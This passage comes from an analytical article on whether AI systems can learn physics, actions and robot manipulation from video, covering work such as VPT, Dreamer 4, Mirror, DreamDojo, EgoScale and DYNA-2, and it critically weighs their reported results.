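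The comparison with pixel prediction is weaker than the headline figures suggest. It includes only one pixel model, VideoMAEv2, which was trained on different data, and LeCun co-wrote the study. Garrido and colleagues themselves say their results don't rule out that pixel predictors or language models can acquire intuitive physics. The test is also fairly coarse. A model can notice that a ball has vanished without knowing the speed at which it should have reappeared, so a network could pass nearly all of IntPhys and still make the errors that Kang and colleagues found. Meta has since released harder benchmarks, including IntPhys 2, and Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* lists human scores beside the models' to show the gap.

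A model that can recognise physically impossible videos can also help a generator make more plausible ones. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2 to rate the plausibility of several candidate videos as a generator produces them, and uses the ratings to guide the search. This method won a Physics-IQ contest in 2025 with a score of 62.64, more than seven points above the previous best. It also raised the larger Cosmos 3 model's score from 43.8 to 48.9. The method doesn't retrain the generators, so they must already have been capable of better physics than they normally show.

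The generator may have learned a good deal about physics but fail to apply it when it produces one video at a time. Or its videos may vary so much that some come out right by chance, in which case the knowledge comes from V-JEPA 2. Either way, the models gained that knowledge from footage they could not interact with. The score is still far below 100, and the winning entry used more computation per video than a generator that gets one try.

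### Other uses for a video model

Levine complained in 2025 that nobody could use what video generators learn for anything except making more clips. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind contested this that September in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). "Zero-shot" means that a model does a task without having been trained for it. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, and treated the eight-second video it produced as its answer. To solve a maze, for instance, Veo 3 had to show something moving along the correct path from start to finish. Other tasks included marking the edges in an image and separating an object from its background, which used to require separate, purpose-built programs.

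Wiedemer and colleagues compare this with the way a single language model began to replace many specialised ones, and they expect the same shift in machine vision. They also compare Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier, to show how fast such models are improving. Their central claim is that a video model can do these things at all, and success with one model is enough to support it. That success is also a fair answer to anyone who says that video prediction leads only to more video. Veo 3's success rate matters more to someone who wants to rely on the model.

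The paper acknowledges that a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and that for some tasks the solution probably came from the language model. The paper treats the two as a single system, which is reasonable for assessing what the product can do, but much less so for assessing what can be learned from video. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about physics. A generator may show an apple falling because it inferred this from the scene, or just because the prompt mentioned a falling apple.

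*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) avoids this problem. It compares a video generator, CogVideoX1.5, with a language model of similar size, Qwen3-4B, on the same puzzles to see how quickly each can acquire a new skill. For the video model, the researchers turned each example into a short clip that showed the puzzle in the first half and the solution in the second. At test time, the model received the puzzle as its opening frame, and its last frame counted as the answer. The text it received was neutral and always the same, so it couldn't get the solution from words. The language model received each puzzle as text, with the grid written out as a list. The researchers froze both pretrained networks and trained only a small set of added parameters on the examples.

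ARC-AGI, the best-known of the tests, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees two to five examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. With two attempts at each puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8.00%. With one attempt, the video model solved 12.50%, while commercial language models from 2024 solved between 8% and 21%. Newer language models score far higher than all of these. The result is therefore a comparison of two small models given equal help, and doesn't show which kind of model is best at such puzzles.

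The video model also needed fewer examples on most of the other tasks. It did better in four games out of five, including Sudoku and Connect 4. In finding routes through grids, it needed up to ten times fewer examples when examples were scarce. It also generalised much more quickly from mazes 13 squares wide to mazes 21 squares wide. The generators trained only on simulated balls failed at this kind of step outside the training range. Mazes and rolling balls are different tasks, but the contrast fits the idea that broad pretraining helps a model extrapolate.

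The exception was chess, where the language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because its training text contained so much chess, as Acuaviva and colleagues suggest. Each model seems to learn fastest on tasks similar to what its pretraining data covered.

But the two models differed in more than their pretraining, because the video model received the puzzles as images and the language model received them as lists of numbers. One result suggests that this matters. Cellular automata are grids in which simple rules decide how each cell changes from one step to the next. In one-dimensional automata, where the grid is a single row and a line of text preserves the layout, the two models needed roughly similar numbers of examples. In two-dimensional automata, the video model again needed fewer. So some of its advantage may come from images showing which cells are neighbours,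 rather than from what it learned from video. Training the same video network on the puzzles without pretraining would help to separate the two effects.

Both studies count against Levine's claim as he put it in 2025, since people can now use video models for things other than making clips. They are much weaker evidence of physical understanding, because solving a Sudoku or a maze doesn't require knowing how physical objects behave. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that current generators capture regularities that go along with physical behaviour, such as things mostly falling downwards, but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether watching alone can produce a true model of how an environment works.

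Motamed and colleagues explain why a video model might not learn how the physical world works. A child playing with toys sees the effects of its own actions, while a model that watches recordings has to tell causes from coincidences without changing anything. It could learn from video that trees sway whenever the wind blows, but never learn that shaking a tree makes no wind.

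## Can an agent learn to act from video that records no actions?

A video model learns which frames tend to follow which. An agent, meaning a model that chooses actions, needs to predict which frame would follow if it pressed a particular key or moved a particular joint. It can't learn this from action-free video alone, however much there is.

In a hypothetical video game, a character stands at a fork in a path and the player has two keys, A and B. In millions of recordings, the character goes left 70% of the time and right 30%. Three different games could produce these recordings. In the first, A means left and players press it 70% of the time. In the second, A means right, B means left, and players press B 70% of the time. In the third, the keys do nothing and the wind blows the character left or right.

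Write $o$ for the current frame, $o'$ for the next one, $a$ for the action and $\pi(a \mid o)$ for how often players choose it. Then

$$p(o' \mid o) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi(a \mid o).$$

Video reveals only the left-hand side. The agent needs $p(o' \mid o, a)$, which describes what each key does, but the sum mixes this with the players' habits, and many different combinations of key effects and habits give the same total.

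An agent may still need only a little practice to learn what the video leaves out. If the keys work at all, a single press of A shows which way round they are. Ruling out the wind takes more presses, but the wind alone would produce ten lefts in a row only about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10}$). The recordings have already shown what both paths look like, so the presses only have to connect keys to outcomes. We can therefore measure how much an agent has learned from watching by how much labelled play or practice it still needs afterwards.

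Most of the experiments use Minecraft, a game in which players dig up a world made of blocks and turn what they find into tools. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, build a crafting table, and make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

### Labelling the video afterwards

OpenAI tried the most direct remedy in 2022, which was to get labels for a little video and train a model to label the rest. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe four steps:

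1. Paid players play Minecraft while software records every key press and mouse movement. The best version of the system used 1,962 hours of this.
2. An inverse dynamics model trains on these recordings.
3. The inverse dynamics model labels about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, which the researchers had filtered from 270,000.
4. Another network learns by behaviour cloning to predict the inferred actions from past frames alone.

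Inferring actions is much easier than cloning them, because the inverse dynamics model can use frames from after the action as well as before it. If the view swings right between two frames, the model can infer that the player moved the mouse right without having to work out the reason. The cloning network has to predict the movement before the view swings, which depends on what the player is trying to do. Baker and colleagues found that inverse dynamics needed roughly a hundred times less data than cloning from the same recordings. Their best inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right.

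The cloned agent learned to chop down trees and make planks, and occasionally built a crafting table. It averaged 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the paid players averaged 5.44. After more cloning on recordings of people building houses, it also made stone tools.

The agent needed reinforcement learning to find diamonds. The researchers rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and let it play about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or over 200,000 hours. By the end it made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people pursuing the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

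The same reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing when it started from a randomly initialised network. Even an agent already facing a tree must attack it 60 times in a row to get one log, and an agent that decided by coin toss whether to attack each time would succeed about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. The video gave the agent habits that let it reach rewards, but it still needed a great deal of practice to get diamonds.

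The labelling itself needed much less data. Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on smaller sets of recordings, then cloned agents from the labels those models produced. The agents crafted nothing when the models had under 10 labelled hours to train on, and improved little or not at all beyond 100, so each labelled hour might be enough for 700 hours of web video. They estimated that enough recordings would cost about $2,000. But they ran this test on a smaller collection of beginners' videos, where the skills are simple, and rarer actions such as smelting iron may need more examples.

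### Learning the labels from the video

An inverse dynamics model can't start without some known actions. Latent action models try to learn a set of labels from the video alone. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, describe the standard design. An encoder $E$ looks at two consecutive frames and produces a code $z$, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

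$$z = E(o, o'), \qquad \hat{o}' = D(o, z).$$

Training reduces $\lVert o' - \hat{o}' \rVert^2$. The code has to be far smaller than a frame, or the encoder could put the whole next frame into it.

At the fork in the path, the decoder already has the character and the scenery. It lacks only the direction the character took, left or right, so one bit is enough. In a game where nothing else changes, that bit matches the player's choice, and a few labelled examples can later connect each of its values to a key.

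In most real footage, a lot else changes. Split the difference between two frames into a part $q$ that the action caused and a part $\varepsilon$ that it didn't, such as passing traffic or a shaking camera:

$$o' - o = q + \varepsilon.$$

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) analyses the case where the encoder and decoder are linear, so they only scale and add their inputs. Training them then amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. If $\varepsilon$ is zero and the code is the right size, the code recovers the true action without labels. Otherwise it keeps whatever varies most. Suppose the code is a single number, hand movements contribute a variance of 4 and independent camera shake contributes 9. Encoding the hand movements leaves an error of 9, while encoding the camera shake leaves an error of 4, so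 the trained code encodes the camera shake. Footage from head-mounted cameras has this problem because turning the head changes nearly every pixel, while moving a hand changes only some.

Lee and colleagues prove a related result for linear models. If the background changes unpredictably enough, the code that minimises the error always contains information about the next frame's background, because the decoder can't get this information anywhere else.

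They also tested LAPA, a latent action model for robots, on recordings of a robot arm and edited copies that showed a different robot making the same movement. The encoder received the current frame from the original and the next frame from the edited copy. The decoder drew something that looked like the other robot, because the code contained a rough picture of the next frame and the decoder copied it. If the code had described only the movement, the decoder would have drawn the original robot in its new position. The swap lowered a standard measure of image similarity by 7.3 decibels when the researchers compared the output with the original robot's next frame, but by only 1.9 when they compared it with the other robot's.

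The paper explains why several known remedies help. One is to replace raw pixels with the output of a vision network that responds weakly to backgrounds, which makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. Another is to train the code to predict something that depends on movement rather than scenery, such as a known action or optical flow (the direction in which each part of the image moves). Flow doesn't depend on the wallpaper's colour, but a panning camera moves the whole image, so flow alone presumably wouldn't remove camera motion.

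Swapping codes between recordings is also effective. The encoder produces a code from one recording of a movement, and the decoder has to use that code to predict another recording of the same movement against a different background. Details that appear in only one recording no longer help. In a small grid world with a movable square and a row of flickering pixels, codes from normal training captured more of the flicker as it got stronger, while codes trained with swapping or with action labels captured little of it. But the web contains few pairs of recordings that show the same movement in different settings.

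Labelling a small share of the video with the true actions may be the practical answer. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that redesigning a latent action model doubled its performance on footage with distracting movement, but the model still did worse than on clean footage. Results improved significantly when the model had the true actions for 2.5% of the data while it learned its action codes. Labels are usually added only after the codes have been learned, when the codes may already represent the distracting movement instead of the actions.

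Optical flow doesn't remove the need for labels either. In *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos*, Fang, Hung and colleagues (2025) used optical flow to learn codes for whole stretches of movement instead of single steps. Their method beat cloning from the same labelled data on a set of simulated robot tasks. For each task, it used 50 videos without actions and 10 recordings with them.

General video models may capture actions better than specialised latent action models do. In *LARY*, Nie, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify the action in a clip from various models' internal representations. The classifiers were right 18% to 21% of the time with three latent action models built for robots, and 77% of the time with V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict summaries of ordinary video and has no component for extracting actions. The robot models' representations were also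 much worse for predicting how a robot's arm had moved. V-JEPA 2 had an advantage in this comparison because its summaries don't have to fit through a narrow bottleneck. But when Nie and colleagues kept the bottleneck and trained latent action models on more varied video with better visual features, accuracy rose to as much as 49%. Much of the robot models' weakness therefore came from their features and training data, and V-JEPA 2 had learned a good deal about actions from predicting ordinary video.

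### Practising inside a learned simulator

In reinforcement learning, an agent needs an environment to practise in, and a partly trained robot can break things in a real one. A world model that accepts actions can replace the real environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built an agent called Dreamer 4 that did not interact with Minecraft during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from its paid players.

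The world model first learns to predict the next frame from past frames and actions. The researchers then add a part that clones the players' actions and another that predicts rewards, using records of when players obtained each item. In the last stage, the agent starts from a recorded moment and chooses its own actions, while the world model generates what follows. Write $R_t$ for the total predicted reward from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and $v_t$ for what the agent had expected at that point. Training makes an action more likely if

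$$A_t = R_t - v_t$$

is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a penalty for straying too far from the cloned behaviour.

This only works if the simulated frames depend on the agent's actions. In the recordings, players who are looking for diamonds tend to find them, so a world model that received the task as input could learn to generate diamonds whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues therefore withhold the task from the part of the model that predicts frames.

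A person tested the result by playing inside the world model, and could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, the person completed five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis generated large structures that nobody had built. This is the kind of mistake to expect from a model that relies too much on what players usually do next and too little on this player's actions.

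In the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found diamonds in 0.7%. No agent had done this before without playing the game during training. But the recordings it learned from all included actions, so the result doesn't show that an agent can learn to act from video without them.

In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how much of the video needs labels recording the player's actions. They trained the world model on all the video but hid most of the actions, then measured how well it predicted the next 16 frames, less than a second of play. They scored accuracy on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without any actions, to 100%, for one trained with all of them. With ten hours of labelled video, the model scored 53% on a measure of pixel error and 75% on a measure of visual structure. With a hundred hours, about 4% of the total, it scored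 85% and 100%.

They conclude that the model gets most of its knowledge from unlabelled video. But the scores show only that a model that has seen plenty of Minecraft can learn the controls from a few labels, because even the model at 0% had trained on all the video. Measuring how much the video contributed would also require a model trained only on the 100 labelled hours.

In another test, the researchers gave the model video of all three Minecraft worlds, but actions only for the main one. The other two, the Nether and the End, have different blocks and scenery. In those two worlds, the model reached 76% and 80% on the two measures. A model that had seen no video of the Nether did poorly there. So the first model could learn what a new world looks like by watching, and apply the controls it had learned in the main world.

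Nobody has shown that an agent trained with 100 labelled hours would find diamonds. The experiment measured only short predictions, and small errors in them could add up over 24,000 actions. The agent also learns by cloning, which requires knowing what the players pressed.

Dreamer 4's experiments also raise a doubt about the value of labelling web video. Hafner and colleagues cloned an agent directly from the paid players' recordings, and it did better than OpenAI's cloned agent. They say their agents used a hundred times less data than OpenAI's, but that counts all 270,000 hours OpenAI started with. Counting only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, the difference is about 28 times. Training methods had also improved in three years, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, a modest amount of clean play with true actions seems to be as useful as a much larger amount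 of web video with inferred ones.

### Using video to guide practice

An agent that can play the game always knows which keys it has just pressed. It can therefore make its own labels, provided that it reaches the situations that matter. Random play rarely does. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, an October paper from MIT, use a video model to lead the agent there. They call the method Mirror, and it repeats four steps:

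1. A video planner receives the frames so far and a task, and generates the frames that an expert player would see next.
2. An inverse dynamics model, which starts out knowing nothing, infers which keys would produce those frames. The program adds some random variation.
3. The agent presses the keys and sees what actually happens.
4. The inverse dynamics model trains on the actual frames and the actual keys.

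Because the last step uses what happened, a failed attempt is still a correct example. If the plan shows the character turning left and the agent jumps instead, the agent gains a correct example of jumping. The planner then makes a new plan from wherever the agent ended up. If the agent reaches a tree and doesn't know how to chop it, the planner keeps showing the tree being chopped until the random variation produces the right key press.

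With $g$ for the task, Mirror relies on there being two ways to divide up the same problem:

$$p(o', a \mid o, g) = p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi(a \mid o, g) = p(o' \mid o, g)\,p(a \mid o, o').$$

Dreamer 4 uses the middle expression, in which both factors involve actions. Mirror uses the expression on the right, in which $p(o' \mid o, g)$ can be learned from video alone and only the inverse dynamics model needs actions. That model leaves out the task, which is strictly correct only if the two frames reveal which action the player took.

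Ryu and colleagues tested what the guidance adds by giving agents ten simple instructions in unfamiliar surroundings. With the same planner, agents succeeded 42% of the time when the inverse dynamics model was trained on random play, 64% when it was trained by guided practice, and 71% when it was trained on human actions. Agents using the random-play model could swim or climb a hill but never chopped a tree, which those using the guided-practice model did every time.

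After five hours of practice, Mirror could complete some longer tasks. It found a cave in 82% of attempts, compared with 95% for people and 27% for a cloned agent based on OpenAI's. It built and photographed a waterfall in 36% of attempts, while the cloned agent never did. Mirror never managed to build an animal pen or a village house.

The table compares the main Minecraft results. The hours of video in its second column are those that each system used without their actions.

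| System | Video used without actions | Play with recorded actions | Practice in the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning only | 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours | None | 0.19 crafting tables an hour |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours | Over 200,000 hours, with rewards | Diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games |
| Dreamer 4 | None | 2,541 hours | None | Diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games |
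| Mirror, with human actions | 2,946 hours, for the planner | About 3,000 hours | None | Diamonds in 5.5% of hour-long games |
| Mirror, with its own practice | 2,946 hours, for the planner | None | 140 hours, without rewards | Iron pickaxe in 15.6% of hour-long games, no diamonds |

Ryu and colleagues take the 5.5% as support for combining a planner with an inverse dynamics model, but it may owe as much to the planner's size and earlier training. They started from a version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 that had already learned from a broad range of video and had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Dreamer 4 has 2 billion and learned only from Minecraft. The 5.5% is also only seven successful games out of 128.

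The last row is the strongest evidence here that watching can replace labels, since 140 hours of practice replaced about 3,000 hours of recorded human actions for tasks up to the iron pickaxe. But the agent also had help that didn't come from video. The planner can't plan an hour ahead, so a hand-written program sets its next goal, using the character's inventory and health read directly from the game. The planner's Minecraft footage was also unusually clean, because it came from OpenAI's paid players, with the actions left out. Larger amounts of messier video haven't yet removed the need for labels. According to Ryu and colleagues, the 2026 agent Pan-4B trained on 500,000 hours of internet video and still used 2,000 hours of expert actions.

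To find out what kept Mirror from finding diamonds, the researchers replaced the planner with an expert agent playing ahead in a copy of the game. Mirror saw the expert's frames but not its key presses, and found diamonds after about 80 hours of practice. So learning the controls was probably not the obstacle. The planner struggled when the agent got into situations that human players rarely film, and it had only a few hours of footage for each of the later stages. In simpler games and simulated robot tasks, the footage came from expert programs and was less varied than human play, which includes mistakes and recoveries, so the researchers had to add recordings of recoveries to make the planner robust enough. The expert in the Minecraft test had itself learned from labels and rewards, so the test doesn't show that a planner could learn to plan that well from video alone.

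No inverse dynamics model can recover actions that leave no trace in the video frames. Ryu and colleagues expect that a small amount of labelled data would fix this. Sometimes missing these actions helps. In the Atari game Assault, the expert kept pressing the fire button when no shot came out, which overheated the gun. Those presses didn't show in the video, so Mirror didn't copy them, and it scored 10% more than the expert.

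Minecraft is also a favourable case because the agent has the same controls as the players in the videos, so it can cause any change they can by pressing the same keys. A robot that learns from film of a cook, however, may have a gripper that cannot make the cook's movements.

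## How far do human video and demonstrations carry robots?

To learn by copying, a robot needs recordings that include a robot's commands. These are scarce because someone has to steer a robot through each task (teleoperation), often with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. *CLAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 27,000 short recordings, about 50 hours in total, that operators made this way on a two-armed robot. Most show the robot picking up objects and putting them down.

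Human video is much cheaper, because a person wearing a camera can do a day's housework with no robot present. But a cook's fingers can do things that a robot's gripper can't. The robot's cameras may also see the scene from another angle, and the video doesn't record the positions of the cook's joints or the force of the fingers. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human videos are not action data for robots.

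Their survey describes several ways round the problem. Engineers can learn latent actions from the video, train a model to predict future frames, track points and objects across the image, or reconstruct the hands in three dimensions and convert their movements into a robot's. They usually use the result to train a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces robot movements.

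Researchers who say that such a model "generalises" may mean that it can handle a new object, a new room, a new task or a new robot. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a robot that picks up a mug it has never seen may still fail when somebody moves the lamp.

### A gap of 100,000 years

In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, wrote in the journal *Science Robotics* that robots face a data gap of 100,000 years. That is roughly how long a person would need to read the text that goes into a large language model. Round numbers give a similar answer. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need

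$$\frac{11 \times 10^{12}}{240 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 87{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

LeCun's 400,000 years assumes twice as much text and a shorter reading day.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists AgiBot World, one of the largest public collections of robot demonstrations, at about 2,900 hours. That is four months of continuous playback, so the text is about 300,000 times as long. If an hour of human video were worth an hour of teleoperation, a million hours of video, or 114 years, would cut the ratio to about 900.

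But reading time is an odd unit for comparing text with movement. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and most can already open a cupboard and get out a cup. Goldberg's figure is a good measure of how far robotics is from repeating what worked for language models, but not of how much data a robot would need with a better way of learning.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. He co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting robots, so he has an interest in this approach, but it does avoid paying people to steer robots that do nothing useful.

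### What a camera can't feel

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks more video won't help much. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light contact. Brooks points to experiments by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match, even though they could still see it.

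He also argues that learning from data worked for speech and images because engineers already knew how to capture and store those signals. Nobody has a comparable way of recording touch.

If Brooks is right, the problem extends to most teleoperation. Zhang and colleagues command each robot arm with seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. None of them is a force. Physics simulators do calculate forces, but they are least reliable where touch matters most. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, describes GAUGE, a test that compared three simulators with measured motion. The largest errors came in sudden contacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape.

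A camera records some effects of force. A sponge flattens under a hand, so a model could learn from video roughly how hard to press one, but a steel bolt looks the same whether the hand holds it loosely or tightly. The match experiment shows that people rely on touch, but it tested somebody who had learned with working fingertips and then lost feeling in them. A robot that learned without touch might find a slower method that relies on sight.

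A direct test would be to train the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch sensors. The main experiments with human video don't make this comparison, but some show which parts of a task the video helps with.

### Knowing which flower to pick up

Zhang and colleagues pretrained their model on about 1,900 hours of robot recordings and 90 hours of human video. They first learned a vocabulary of movements from the robot recordings, then matched changes in the human video to it. One experiment compared the full model with a version trained without human video.

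| Test | What was unfamiliar | Success with human video | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | Nothing | 90% | 80% |
| Moving objects | The objects | 80% | 75% |
| Putting two named flowers in a vase | Nothing | 35% | 30% |
| Putting two named flowers in a vase | The combination of flowers | 35% | 5% |
| Average | | 60.0% | 47.5% |

The average fell by 12.5 percentage points, and the new flower combinations account for more than half of that. If each success rate comes from 20 attempts, as in the paper's main tests, one attempt changes it by five points. Only the fall from 35% to 5%, or from seven successes to one, is large enough to take seriously by itself.

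The objects and flower combinations were unfamiliar only in that they were missing from the robot recordings. For these tests, the researchers had filmed people handling the new objects and all five flowers. The people wore a head-mounted camera with a viewpoint close to the robot's, and opened and closed their hands like a gripper. Learning from this footage is very different from learning from whatever videos people upload.

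Human video taught the robot which flower an instruction meant, but did little to improve its skill at putting the flower in a vase. The researchers tested another version of the model on new flower combinations and counted the causes of failure. The robot reached for the wrong flower in 8 of 20 attempts without human video, and never with it. It picked up the right flower but failed to put it in the vase 7 times without human video, and 9 times with it.

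In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated the position of people's hands from the video and converted it directly into robot commands. The estimates were noisy enough to make the robot perform worse at some settings. Both results fit Brooks's objection, but neither shows that a lack of touch data is the cause, because poor estimates of hand position would lead to similar failures.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025), researchers at Physical Intelligence, Levine's company, tracked people's hands in video and treated them as one more kind of robot. They then tested robots on things that only the human video had shown, including new rooms, new objects and a new rule for sorting eggs by colour. Adding the video to the training data nearly doubled performance in these tests, but only when the model had already learned from a wide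 variety of robots, places and tasks. Models with little of this robot pretraining gained almost nothing.

The robots could already handle eggs and only had to learn the rule. If the finding holds for other companies' models, human video extends what robots have learned from teleoperation, and someone still has to collect a lot of teleoperation data first.

### Predicting what a robot's hand will do

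Human video might be more useful for teaching a robot what happens to objects than for teaching it how to move, since a cup falls the same way whether a person or a robot knocks it over. Gao and colleagues used this idea to build DreamDojo, a world model that generates video from robot commands. They trained an existing video generator first on 44,711 hours of first-person human video, with latent actions in place of commands, and then on recordings from the robot they wanted to simulate.

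They tested it on an already familiar humanoid robot, which handled objects and made movements that were absent from the robot recordings, such as patting a toy or reaching for something and missing. In some tests they also edited the background.

The gains were modest. On a test with household objects, pretraining with latent actions lowered the average squared error between predicted and real video by roughly 9%, judging by the image-similarity scores. Pretraining on the same footage without latent actions made little difference. On a second test, the reductions were about 7% with latent actions and 5% without. So the human video helped more when the model also had some account of what people were doing in it.

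Adding more video helped surprisingly little. Gao and colleagues got between two thirds and just over three quarters of the whole collection's improvement, depending on the test, when they pretrained on only the 55 hours filmed in their laboratory. That footage showed people at tabletops, probably much like the robot's surroundings. Each version also trained for the same number of steps, and a longer run might have made better use of the larger collection.

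People can notice differences between videos that pixel scores don't capture. Twelve volunteers compared videos from the smaller DreamDojo model and the original generator, which had trained on the same robot data. In scenes with new backgrounds, they preferred the DreamDojo model about 63% of the time, both for physics and for following the commands. The benefit was clearer here than in the pixel scores, but the test had only 50 scenes.

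DreamDojo is also useful for choosing between robot models. In a fruit-packing task, its predicted success rates correlated almost perfectly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were often too high, which Gao and colleagues think is because the model is poor at generating subtle failures. Video is especially poor at showing the cause of some of these failures, such as a pear slipping out of a gripper because the grip was slightly too weak.

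### Fifty demonstrations on a new robot

In *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model without robot data. They derived codes called latent actions from first-person human video, using an image-segmentation program to locate the hands so that the codes would describe them rather than the background. The model then learned to predict these codes from an image and an instruction.

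The model still had to learn how a particular robot moves, so the researchers trained it on about 50 robot demonstrations of each task, or 500 for the ten tasks in their simulated test. It then succeeded 67.7% of the time on average. A model from Physical Intelligence, trained on large amounts of robot data, scored 65.2%, and two methods that learn from demonstrations alone scored about 50%.

The robot was new to the model, which had seen only human hands before the demonstrations. It was tested on the demonstrated tasks in similar uncluttered scenes, so the test provides little evidence about new tasks or rooms. This may be why the result looks so different from Physical Intelligence's finding. Xu and colleagues asked whether watching people makes it quicker to learn a demonstrated task, while Physical Intelligence asked whether a robot can do a task that only people have shown it.

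The comparison also doesn't show how much the human video contributed. The stronger models differ in design as well as training data, and Xu and colleagues don't report results for a version of their own model trained without the video.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do include that kind of comparison in *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models*, a paper from Meta dated 5 October. They trained the part of their model that controls the robot by having it help predict future frames in a mixture of human video and robot recordings, with no record of the actions. They then gave the model demonstrations in tidy simulated scenes and tested it in scenes the simulator had altered at random.

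| Demonstrations per task | Success in altered scenes, no such pretraining | Success in altered scenes, with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| 25 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| 50 | 69.7% | 73.6% |

With the pretraining, the model performed better after 25 demonstrations than it did after 50 without it, so watching video can save about half of the teleoperation. The benefit shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. In the altered scenes, An and colleagues' model scored well above the best rival system's 55.7% even without the extra pretraining, so most of its lead came from other parts of the design. The full model scored 88.5% in the tidy scenes and about 15 percentage points less in the altered ones.

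On a real robot arm, without extra training for the three tasks, the model succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. DreamZero, a model from Nvidia, succeeded in 10, and all five of its failures came on the instruction to put a cube to the left of a bowl. Neither model failed on the other two tasks. The difference in results suggests better understanding of one instruction more than better control of the arm.

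### Does a million hours help?

None of these experiments used a large fraction of the human video that exists, and robots might become much more capable with more of it. Nvidia's *EgoScale* (2026) tested this with 20,854 hours of human video that came with labels for the hand movements. It reports a log-linear scaling law, which means that the prediction error on held-out recordings, $L$, falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours of video, $N$:

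$$L = a - b \log_{10} N.$$

Every tenfold increase in video lowers the error by the same amount, $b$, so each further reduction of $b$ takes ten times as much additional video as the last. The line must eventually flatten, because the error can't fall below zero.

*EgoScale* found a strong correlation between lower prediction error and better robot performance. The robots had multi-fingered hands, which resemble human hands more than grippers do. After training on a small amount of matched human and robot data, the model could learn a new task from a single robot demonstration. NVIDIA reports that average success was 54% higher than for a model without the pretraining.

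In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model trained on over a million hours of first-person human video. The company said that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data", without levelling off. It called this the first human-to-robot scaling law, although *EgoScale* had described one six months earlier.

According to topicqueue, Dyna trained the same model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video. It tested the models on 39 tasks with two-armed robots without training them on any robot data, so the robot's body was new to them. Every score improved with more video. On a separate set of 14 tasks, Dyna gave the models some robot data, and their combined scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, in order of increasing video.

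The scores rise with each tenfold increase in hours, by 8 points, then 17, then 8. At the average of 11 points, ten million hours would bring the score to about 64%, and a score in the high nineties would take around ten billion hours, which is more than an hour of filming from everyone alive. This extrapolation from four numbers is crude, and more robot data might close the gap sooner, but steady progress on a logarithmic scale can require very large amounts of data.

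Performance on individual tasks improved abruptly. The robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. If the result holds up, it is a problem for Brooks's argument, because turning a key is the kind of contact-heavy task for which people rely on touch. It also means that customers couldn't use a smooth average to predict when the task they care about will start to work.

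Nobody outside Dyna seems to have tested the claim yet. The company chose the tasks, ran the robots and scored the results, and topicqueue reports that Dyna has released no model, code or data. Of the 39 tasks, 27 come from a public dataset, so outsiders could repeat part of the evaluation, but they would need another model trained on a comparable amount of video.

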